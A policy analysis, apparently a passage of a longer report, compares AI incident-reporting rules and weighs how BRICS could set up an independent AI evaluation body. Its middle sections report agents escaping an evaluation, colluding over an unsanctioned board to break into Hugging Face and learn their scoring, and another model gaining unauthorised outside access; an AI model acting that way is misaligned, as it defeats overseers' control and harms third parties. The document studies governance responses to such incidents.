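California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred | 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
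| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The same four kinds of harm |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Death or injury after loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
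| Paris Call | Nobody has to | Companies and governments that choose to share | None | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of serious harm |

California's threshold for property damage is much higher than the EU's. The state defines a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

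The EU's definition is wider but hard to apply. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about agents that took over a German wiki, but Hennis doubts that the episode caused any of the four harms. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on another event, the "RubyGems" incident, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Another gap is that the Act never mentions near misses, although the code requires companies to consider them when they review their own risk assessments.

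The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is working on a common format for reporting AI incidents. It has published a framework listing what a report should contain, and it runs a monitor that collects news reports of incidents. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) said that EU incident monitoring would align with the OECD's work "wherever possible". Neither the framework nor the monitor requires companies to report incidents, and the monitor can't find incidents that companies have kept secret.

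### The Paris Call

The newest attempt to share warnings across borders is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Six states and ten companies signed it that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list stayed open, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. No BRICS country appears on either list. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

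The signatories say they are committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". On serious incidents, however, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Shared alerts therefore remain something to discuss, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had reason to complain that the declaration is too weak.

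### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

In the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). About 700 agents coordinated the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They used an unsanctioned message board and kept going for several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

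Under EU law, any duty to report the incident would have fallen on OpenAI. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Others doubt that the Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

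OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The office found the documents insufficient and sent the company a request for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting. Anthropic also received a request because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August, the month after the break-in.

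California officials, by contrast, said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's own law, SB 53, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The break-in caused no known injuries and far less than a billion dollars in damage. The only remaining ground for reporting is the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The agents did get around their isolation, but the clause also requires that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

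Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law. The state's attorney general investigated anyway, subpoenaed the company and sued it on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. A government can therefore pursue a company without an incident report once the facts are public, so reporting duties matter most for incidents that are not yet public.

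Under these rules, no BRICS government would have received a report of the break-in. South Africa learned of it because OpenAI announced it. EU reports go to the AI Office and to authorities inside the EU. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, according to the reporting section on Counsel Stack, which does not list foreign governments. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without names.

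### Why "mandatory" needs national law

A BRICS declaration is a political statement by governments. It places no duty on OpenAI or DeepSeek, and BRICS has no regulator or court that could fine them. ITWeb Africa reports that the leaders' 2025 guidelines on AI cover only non-military uses and that members are to apply them through domestic or applicable international frameworks. For incident reporting to be mandatory across BRICS, each country would need a law defining who must report, which incidents are serious, how soon they must be reported, and what happens to a company that fails to report them.

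Some members have cybersecurity rules to build on. Since 2022, India has required organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and its list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. Since November 2025, China has given network operators at most four hours to report the more serious incidents. But such rules apply mainly to the organisation whose systems are affected. In July that would have been Hugging Face, which could describe the attack but not what OpenAI's agents were doing beforehand. To cover that earlier activity, an AI law would have to require the developer to report.

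A reporting requirement could also cover foreign developers. The EU obliges American companies to report because they offer their models in Europe, and India or Brazil could set the same condition. Ethiopia would have less leverage, since a company would lose little revenue by leaving so small a market. Members therefore have good reason to agree on one definition of an incident and one reporting form. They could take both largely from the OECD, which would save years of drafting and make their reports comparable with Europe's.

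Other members would gain most from China's incident reports. If Beijing required its developers to report incidents and shared the reports, other members would learn about problems in models that their own companies and ministries use. No existing arrangement gives them this information. It is doubtful that Beijing would agree, because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. California's officials must weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sending a report even to another American authority. The eleven BRICS governments, which don't all trust one another, would probably start by sharing less, such as a short notice naming the model and the kind of harm, with advice for users.

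### Safeguards that rise with capability

Ramaphosa asked for "progressively stronger safeguards", which several AI companies say they already use. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and defines in advance the level at which ordinary protections would no longer be enough. It tests each new model, and if the model reaches that level, the company must add protections before going further. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical", as GPT-6.2 Astra now is for hacking, also needs them during development, when only the company's own staff and systems use it.

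The EU code turns this practice into a commitment. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk by capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and judge whether the risk is acceptable before they proceed. California requires developers to publish their thresholds and protections, review them every year and publish changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. They must also send the state a quarterly assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But in both places, companies set their own thresholds. The Paris Call contains no shared risk limits either.

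China has comparable frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models under one in which a green result allows routine deployment, yellow calls for stronger protections and a controlled release, and red means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory cannot impose this framework on other companies. A national framework from September 2025, which is guidance rather than law, grades a system's risk by where people use it, how widely they use it and how capable it is. A modest model used in many hospitals could therefore rank as a higher risk than a more capable one used in a video game. This makes sense for everyday harm, but less sense for a model that could help build a weapon.

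In 2025 BRICS leaders linked safeguards to accountability and compliance with legislation. If safeguards were linked to capability, the proposed mechanism would have a clear role in determining whether a model had crossed a threshold, since a company under commercial pressure has reasons to find that its model hasn't. Members could also set common thresholds instead of accepting each company's. Enforcement would still be national, so if a Chinese model crossed a threshold, only China could stop its release. For an open-weight model, it would have to act before the weights were published.

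### Human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013 to argue that people should keep control over each attack. Diplomats began using it in UN talks in Geneva the following year but have never agreed on what it means. BRICS countries are also divided on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 India and Russia were two of the four countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on them.

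In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition of meaningful human control, with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. A person who clicks "approve" on decisions they don't understand does not meet the second condition.

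Campaigners now apply the phrase "meaningful human control" to advanced AI in general. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that such control will become increasingly difficult in the coming years. After the summer's incidents, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, made much the same point as Ramaphosa, saying that AI "must remain under human direction" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Almost any government could agree to that, because it doesn't specify what developers must do.

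For a system that advises a doctor, control could mean that the doctor makes the decision. People can't feasibly approve every step when 700 agents each take thousands of actions, so control has to come from limits on what the agents can reach, monitoring to detect when they break those limits, and a reliable way to stop them. The developers that signed the Paris Call promised the last of these for any model "within their control", including models still in training or used only by their own staff. That promise covers a case like the July attack, but the attack went on for days, so a shutdown would have helped only if somebody had noticed in time. The promise also excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, because these are not within the developers' control.

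A BRICS body could make the principle more useful by turning it into tests, such as whether an agent stops when told to or whether a monitor catches it trying to leave its test environment. The institutes' tools would be enough for much of this testing. Without such tests, a written principle would add little to what companies and governments have already said.

### Paying for sovereign AI capacity

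Investment in sovereign capacity would give developing countries more AI, whereas the other elements on Ramaphosa's list are ways to check or restrain it. Such investment is also much easier to defend in a national budget than evaluation is, because a data centre in Pretoria mainly serves South Africa, while any country can use a published evaluation.

In 2025, BRICS leaders held that AI frameworks must narrow the digital divide as well as address security and ethical risks, according to CADE's *BRICS Leaders Agree on Joint Approach to Technology, Finance, and Global Challenges*. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, also treats industrial upgrading and safeguards together, as "development imperatives".

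Several funding plans already exist outside BRICS. Guterres has set a target of $3 billion for his proposed Global Fund on AI, which would build basic capacity in developing countries. African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for their continent at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. That November the United Arab Emirates, a BRICS member, announced $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. These figures are targets and pledges, so actual spending may differ.

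BRICS also has its own bank, the New Development Bank in Shanghai. Ramaphosa supported its "balanced and gradual expansion" in the same speech, SAnews reports, though he did not connect it with AI. The bank could plausibly lend for a data centre, which can earn money by renting out its computers. A testing body earns little or nothing, so it would need regular government contributions, which are harder to secure than a loan.

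Evaluation budgets are small by comparison. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI, less than a twentieth of what Guterres wants for his fund. But small budgets are easy to cut, and governments at the UN consultations ranked capacity-building first. If the members gave the mechanism one budget for both, testing would probably lose money to capacity-building. The two would also compete for specialists, because engineers who can build hard tests for AI agents can usually earn more by building the agents.

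BRICS members can share equipment. California's SB 53, as described in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets rules for developers and also creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. BRICS members could similarly require any computing centre they finance together to reserve a few per cent of its time for evaluators, and pay the evaluators' salaries separately.

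## How BRICS would create the body and whether it could be independent

BRICS has no charter or permanent secretariat, so no official had a duty to act on Ramaphosa's speech after the summit. All eleven members would have to agree to create an evaluation body, and then choose between a treaty organisation with its own staff and a looser network of national laboratories. That choice would largely determine how independent the body could be, because a treaty can remove a single government's power to block a finding, while each laboratory in a looser network would remain under its own government.

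### From a speech to a working institution

A leader's proposal normally goes first to the sherpas, the senior officials who represent the leaders between summits. They find out who objects and which ministers should handle it. AI evaluation could go to the ministers of science, communications or foreign affairs. Science ministers would probably treat it as research cooperation, while foreign ministers would worry more about sovereignty and the UN. The ministers can set up a working group to study the idea. If the proposal gets past this stage, the sherpas negotiate a sentence or two about it for the next leaders' declaration, and detailed drafting follows.

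The wording of that sentence shows how far a proposal has got. In New Delhi the leaders took note of the inequality panel that South Africa and Brazil wanted, which commits nobody to anything. They went further in March 2012, when India raised the idea of the New Development Bank, the group's own lender, at an earlier New Delhi summit. The leaders told their finance ministers to study whether such a bank was feasible, form a joint working group and report back within a year. In Durban in 2013 they agreed to establish it. A similar instruction would be the first real sign of progress on Ramaphosa's mechanism.

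BRICS has little central administration. When its foreign ministers met in New York in September 2025, they noted the need for a common database of the group's own documents, according to SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025). With so little administration, BRICS could hardly run a secure testing laboratory itself, so one of its members would have to run it.

Officials at least have a forum where they could start. Xi told the Johannesburg summit in August 2023 that members had agreed to launch an AI study group under the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, an existing research link. He wanted the group to exchange information, guard against risks and develop standards for governing AI. South Africa could ask it to draft the body's terms of reference without waiting for the leaders to create a new group.

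### How one member can block a decision

BRICS works by consensus, so any member can block a joint declaration. This nearly happened in 2026, when Iran and the United Arab Emirates disagreed sharply over the conflict in West Asia and both hardened their positions early in the negotiations. Officials settled the wording through back-channel talks that lasted until the opening day of the summit, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026), a Press Trust of India story.

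Although the dispute was unrelated to AI, it could have blocked the AI passages, because the leaders adopt the whole declaration or none of it. Similarly, BRICS foreign ministers left Rio de Janeiro without a joint statement in April 2025 because Egypt and Ethiopia objected to wording that favoured South Africa for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Brazil instead issued a statement in its own name as chair, which did not bind the other members.

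Consensus also makes it easy for a government to oppose the evaluation mechanism quietly, by asking for further study instead of voting against it. Several members may have reasons to do so. India told the UN's Global Dialogue that discussions of AI governance belong at the UN, China already has its own AI organisation to promote, and any member might not want foreign scientists examining its companies.

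The rule applies only to what BRICS does as a group, so three or four members could still test a model together and publish the result, as Singapore and South Korea did inside the institutes' network. Members serious about the idea could start that way and ask the others to join once they had results.

### The bank and the vaccine centre

BRICS has built institutions in two ways. The New Development Bank is an international organisation with a treaty, capital and employees. The BRICS Vaccine Research and Development Centre, which Ramaphosa praised in his speech, connects institutions that already existed.

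| | New Development Bank | Vaccine Research and Development Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders first take up the idea | March 2012 | July 2018 |
| Founding act | Treaty, signed in July 2014 and in force from July 2015 | Online launch in March 2022, without a treaty |
| Time from idea to opening | 40 months | 44 months |
| Money | $100 billion authorised, $50 billion of it subscribed at the start | The national institutions' own funds |
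| Staff | A president and permanent staff | Employees of the national institutions |
| Location | Headquarters in Shanghai, with regional offices | Institutions in the five original members |

The bank's five founders each subscribed $10 billion and had to pay in $2 billion of it over several years. The bank can call on the rest if it runs short. Each founder received the same number of votes, even though China's economy was larger than those of the other four combined. The founders also agreed that China would host the headquarters, the first president would come from India, and South Africa would host the first regional office.

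The voting rules matter more for an evaluation body. Most of the bank's decisions need only a simple majority. The most important ones need two thirds of the voting power and the support of four of the five founders, so formally no government can block a decision alone. The founders accepted these rules in a treaty, even though they insist on consensus in their declarations.

The bank has also acted against the interests of one of its owners. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it put new transactions in Russia on hold. It had strong commercial reasons to do so, because it borrows on international markets and needs a good credit rating. An evaluation body would have no lenders, and it is uncertain what else would lead it to act against a powerful member's interests.

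The vaccine centre is a much simpler arrangement. It links the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation in Brazil, the Smorodintsev influenza institute in Russia, the Indian Council of Medical Research, the South African Medical Research Council and, for China, the vaccine manufacturer Sinovac. Creating it did not require parliaments to ratify anything or countries to pay for a new building, but the centre can do only what its national partners choose to do. An AI version would link a strong group of Chinese laboratories with much weaker ones elsewhere.

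A loose link isn't necessarily quicker to set up, either. The vaccine centre took four months longer than the bank, even though a pandemic broke out in the meantime and added urgency. If Ramaphosa's mechanism moved at the bank's pace, governments would sign a treaty in January 2029 and the body would open a year later, when the models on sale today would be long out of date.

A third precedent may suit testing better than the other two. In August 2021 the space agencies of the five original members signed an agreement to share data from satellites they already owned. It set out what each agency would contribute and did not create a new organisation. AI laboratories could similarly commit to running an agreed test on an agreed open-weight model and giving each other their complete records. An agreement of a few pages, signed by laboratory directors, would be enough.

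BRICS has considered an independent evaluator before, in finance. At the Goa summit in 2016, its leaders welcomed work by experts on an independent BRICS credit rating agency, an alternative to the big three Western firms. BRICS then discussed the agency for years without creating it. Part of the difficulty is that investors would have to trust ratings from an agency with close ties to the governments it rates. A body that evaluated AI would likewise need the trust of hospitals, banks and ministries, because its reports would be of little use if only their sponsors believed them.

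### Follow-up since September

There is no public sign that the proposal moved forward between the summit and early December 2026. South Africa does not appear to have circulated a draft, and no other member has publicly adopted the idea. Officials may be discussing it privately, and three months is a short time in BRICS diplomacy.

AI came up again in the meantime, when representatives of the members' parliaments met in New Delhi on 27 October and backed "equitable access to AI for the Global South", according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). Such access is close to the sovereign capacity on Ramaphosa's list and has little to do with evaluation.

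BRICS proposals can stay under discussion for years. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, proposed a New Investment Platform at the Kazan summit in October 2024. In New Delhi, South Africa welcomed "continued discussions" on it, SAnews reports.

### What BRICS has already agreed about the UN

BRICS leaders adopted their statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. In the summit's main declaration, they introduced the statement with a call for a collective global effort "with the United Nations at its core", in accordance with each country's laws. SAnews reported that the BRICS foreign ministers, meeting in New York that September, called for inclusive and representative governance of AI "under the United Nations", with meaningful participation by developing countries.

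The two phrases differ slightly. An arrangement with the UN at its core can include other organisations, while one under the UN sounds like a single hierarchy. But this difference in wording is weak evidence, because "under" comes from a news agency's summary.

The members' actions show more clearly how they understand the promise. In July 2026 Brazil, Russia, China, Ethiopia and Indonesia signed a treaty creating an AI organisation outside the UN, and Iran followed within weeks. They evidently don't believe that the Rio language stops them from founding other bodies. Guterres attended the signing ceremony, which suggests that he agreed.

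A BRICS evaluation body would therefore honour the Rio commitment if it were a laboratory that tested models and gave its results to the UN panel, because the panel depends on other people's tests. It would be harder to defend if it wrote rules for AI and asked other countries to follow them, or if it were a second expert panel whose conclusions competed with the UN panel's. South Africa could remove most of the doubt with one clause in the founding text requiring the body to send everything it publishes to the UN panel.

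The ministers also reaffirmed sovereign equality and "full consultation and consensus". These principles are harder to reconcile with independent evaluation than the ministers' references to the UN. If every member has to agree to every step, a government can indefinitely delay a report on a company from its own country without breaking any rule.

### China's plans for AI cooperation

Xi's AI proposals at the New Delhi summit are further developed than Ramaphosa's. On 12 September he proposed a "Brics Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Empowering New Industrialisation", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). The next day, at the session where Ramaphosa spoke, Xi announced five more initiatives, on AI, trade and investment, digital industry, smart manufacturing and training, as listed in Xinhua's *Xi proposes initiatives on "greater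 BRICS" cooperation* (2026).

The AI initiative is a BRICS open-source zone, which China will lead in building. "Zone" could mean a website for downloading models, a programme of joint projects or a physical place. China also promised to support cooperation on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and to hold training courses, Xinhua reported. The aim is an open "ecosystem" for AI, which Ramaphosa departed from his script to endorse.

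The leaders' declaration did not explicitly endorse Xi's AI plans, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, in which the BRICS research platform BISEP summarizes a Japan Times report. This is weak evidence of resistance, since the leaders adopted the declaration before Xi announced the zone. But it means neither his zone nor Ramaphosa's mechanism has the group's formal backing.

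The two ideas could work together. A zone that distributes open models would be a natural place to publish test results, so that a ministry in Addis Ababa choosing a model could see how it behaves in Amharic and how easily someone can make it misbehave. However, the country running the zone would have an interest in those models being popular, so evaluators who worked for the zone would have a conflict of interest.

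#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's larger project is the World AI Cooperation Organization. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement less than a year later, on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The New Development Bank took more than twice as long to go from proposal to signing. China could move faster because it wrote the plan and offered the host city, and because countries that disliked the idea could stay out instead of blocking it.

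At least six of the eleven BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement. The ministry names Russia and Indonesia alongside China, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Brazil. Ethiopia's innovation minister also signed, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Iran's ambassador signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). South Africa, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are not among the signatories named in these accounts, but none of the accounts gives a full list, so some of the five may have signed.

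Ten of the original 29 signatories are African, by AsiaOne's count, which is more than the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary suggested.

The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. He promised to get it working, with a focus on cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (Xinhua).

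RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account by a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. Testing models is not among them. But the organisation also aims to promote safe and trustworthy AI, and a safety standard is of little use unless somebody tests whether models meet it. The organisation could therefore start evaluating models later without much change to its purpose.

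Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed it as a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi launched in 2023. Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. That concern also applies to any organisation that depends heavily on one sponsor.

#### China's chairmanship in 2027

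China will chair BRICS in 2027 and host the next summit. It will have no extra vote, but it will convene meetings, propose priorities and circulate first drafts. BISEP expects China to return to AI governance that year.

China might back Ramaphosa's mechanism, because it has laboratories that could do much of the work and a favourable report from an international body would help Chinese models abroad. Or it could keep the mechanism off the agenda and let the proposal lapse. The most likely outcome is probably that China would make the mechanism part of the open-source zone or the World AI Cooperation Organization. At the New Delhi summit, Xi invited BRICS members to join that organisation, and most already have. South Africa would then get an evaluation body sooner than if BRICS built one from scratch, but China would host it and would have written most of its terms.

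South Africa may get a better opportunity in 2028 if it chairs BRICS again, because it could then put its own draft before the leaders. It chaired the group in 2018 and 2023, following China both times, and the same order would make it chair in 2028. But BRICS has since more than doubled in size, and the newer members may want their turn.

### Five tests of independence

Ramaphosa did not say whether the evaluation should be independent of companies, governments or both. Five practical questions help to judge how independent a body is, and by these measures the existing bodies are not perfectly independent.

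| Question | UN panel | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General | Each government, for its own institute |
| Who pays? | The UN's existing budget, governments and private donors | Each institute's own government |
| Who can stop publication? | No government approves the text | The institute and, in principle, the government above it |
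| Who grants access to models? | Nobody, as the panel runs no tests | Developers, by voluntary agreement; nobody for open-weight models |
| Who handles conflicts of interest? | Members declare their interests, but the founding resolution names nobody to check them | Each government, under its own rules |

#### Appointing the experts

BRICS would most naturally let each government name one expert. That would treat the members equally, but an expert who hoped to be reappointed would have a reason to please their own government. It would be better to choose experts through an open call and a selection committee, and to appoint them for a single long term that nobody could renew or cut short. The national science academies could run the selection, since eight of them have already endorsed a joint AI network, but some are less independent of their governments than others. The Chinese Academy of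 Sciences, for example, is a state institution that reports to the State Council, China's cabinet.

#### Paying for the work

If each laboratory funded its own testing, China would pay for most of it and would therefore choose most of what the body tested. Equal contributions, as at the bank, would spread influence more fairly, but a member could still stop paying after an unwelcome report. Zhang reports that in the New Delhi Declaration, BRICS leaders deplored states that undermine multilateral institutions by withholding the contributions they owe.

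An endowment would protect the body better than annual payments, because no finance minister could cut off its income in response to a result. If each of the eleven members made a single payment of $20 million, a hundredth of what each founder paid into the bank, the endowment would hold $220 million. At a 4% return, it would produce about $8.8 million a year, enough to support a small laboratory, though not one on the scale of Britain's AISI.

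#### Stopping publication

Control over publication is probably the most important of the five, because even a well-staffed, well-funded evaluator is of little use if a government can keep its findings secret. Under the usual BRICS rule, all eleven governments would have to approve a joint report. China could then delay a report on DeepSeek's models, and Russia could delay one on Sberbank's. Either could do this without openly refusing, by asking for more analysis.

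A founding text could make publication the default. The developer would get, for example, 30 days to point out errors and fix security holes, after which the laboratory would publish unless a large majority of members voted for a delay. The laboratory could leave out details that would help an attacker. BRICS governments accepted majority voting on loans in the bank's treaty, but they may be less willing to accept it for embarrassing test results.

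If the body were a link between national laboratories, each laboratory could publish under its own name, and the others could not stop it, though its own government could. A Brazilian laboratory could then report freely on a Chinese model, and a Chinese laboratory on an American one, but readers would learn to discount what each wrote about models from its own country.

#### Granting access

A BRICS body could publish a critical report and still keep the open-weight models it had already downloaded. For closed or unreleased models, it would need the consent of developers and sometimes of Beijing, so after a harsh report on one model it could be denied access to the next. Access may get narrower. According to BISEP, official commentary around the summit indicated that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models.

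#### Handling conflicts of interest

Many of the people best able to test models work for organisations that build them, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Sberbank. BRICS has tolerated similar ties to producers, as when it accepted a vaccine manufacturer as China's partner in the vaccine centre. That did little harm because the centre develops vaccines rather than evaluating them.

The obvious rule for an evaluator is that nobody tests their own employer's model and someone outside the body checks declarations of interest. But this rule would be difficult for BRICS, because if Chinese laboratories had to step aside from testing Chinese models, weaker laboratories would have to test the models that BRICS countries use most. A workable compromise would let Chinese specialists help design a test while laboratories in two other countries ran it and marked the results.

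### The objection that China would dominate

China's influence is a concern in all five tests. China would be by far the strongest member, with the best laboratories and most of the computing power, and the body would examine Chinese developers' models most often. China also hosts the bank and the World AI Cooperation Organization, and it will chair BRICS while the members decide how to handle Ramaphosa's proposal. Critics can reasonably ask whether the body would publish anything that harmed a Chinese company.

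Supporters can reply that the institutes' network has a similar problem. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its institute promises to advocate for American interests. The institute also evaluates Chinese models, though it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls aimed at Chinese AI companies. Britain coordinates the network, hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind and relies on American companies for access to their unreleased models. These two countries have the network's most prominent testing institutes, and smaller members such as Kenya have mostly supported tests that others ran.

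The reply works against anyone who treats the network as a neutral standard that BRICS could never meet. It is less useful to a government deciding whether to believe a BRICS report, because a biased evaluator is no more reliable when another is biased too. The network also has two advantages over a BRICS body. Each institute can publish alone, so Britain doesn't need American permission to report on an American model. The network includes the EU's AI Office, which has legal power over American developers, whereas no BRICS member outside China has tried to exercise comparable authority over a Chinese AI developer.

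The body's independence would also depend on political conditions inside the countries. American companies face hostile journalists, shareholders and courts, and California is suing OpenAI over the July break-in. A Chinese laboratory that published damaging findings about a national champion would have far fewer protectors. But Chinese testers already publish on the dangerous capabilities of Chinese models, so fears that they would hide everything are exaggerated. They would more likely publish technical results freely and become cautious when a finding touched on politics or a company Beijing was promoting abroad.

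The objection is therefore much stronger against a body that China hosts and that needs unanimous approval for its reports than against an agreement under which laboratories in India, Brazil and South Africa test Chinese open-weight models and publish the results themselves. Those three countries already meet as IBSA, a forum they founded in 2003, and could begin without the other eight BRICS members.

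A good early trial would be to repeat the American institute's 2025 test of DeepSeek's agents, using the company's current models, which are easy to download. If a BRICS team got a similar result and published it with full records, that would give the team more credibility than any clause in a founding treaty. If the team found that the Americans had been unfair, other governments would have good reason to want a second evaluator, provided they could check the team's work.
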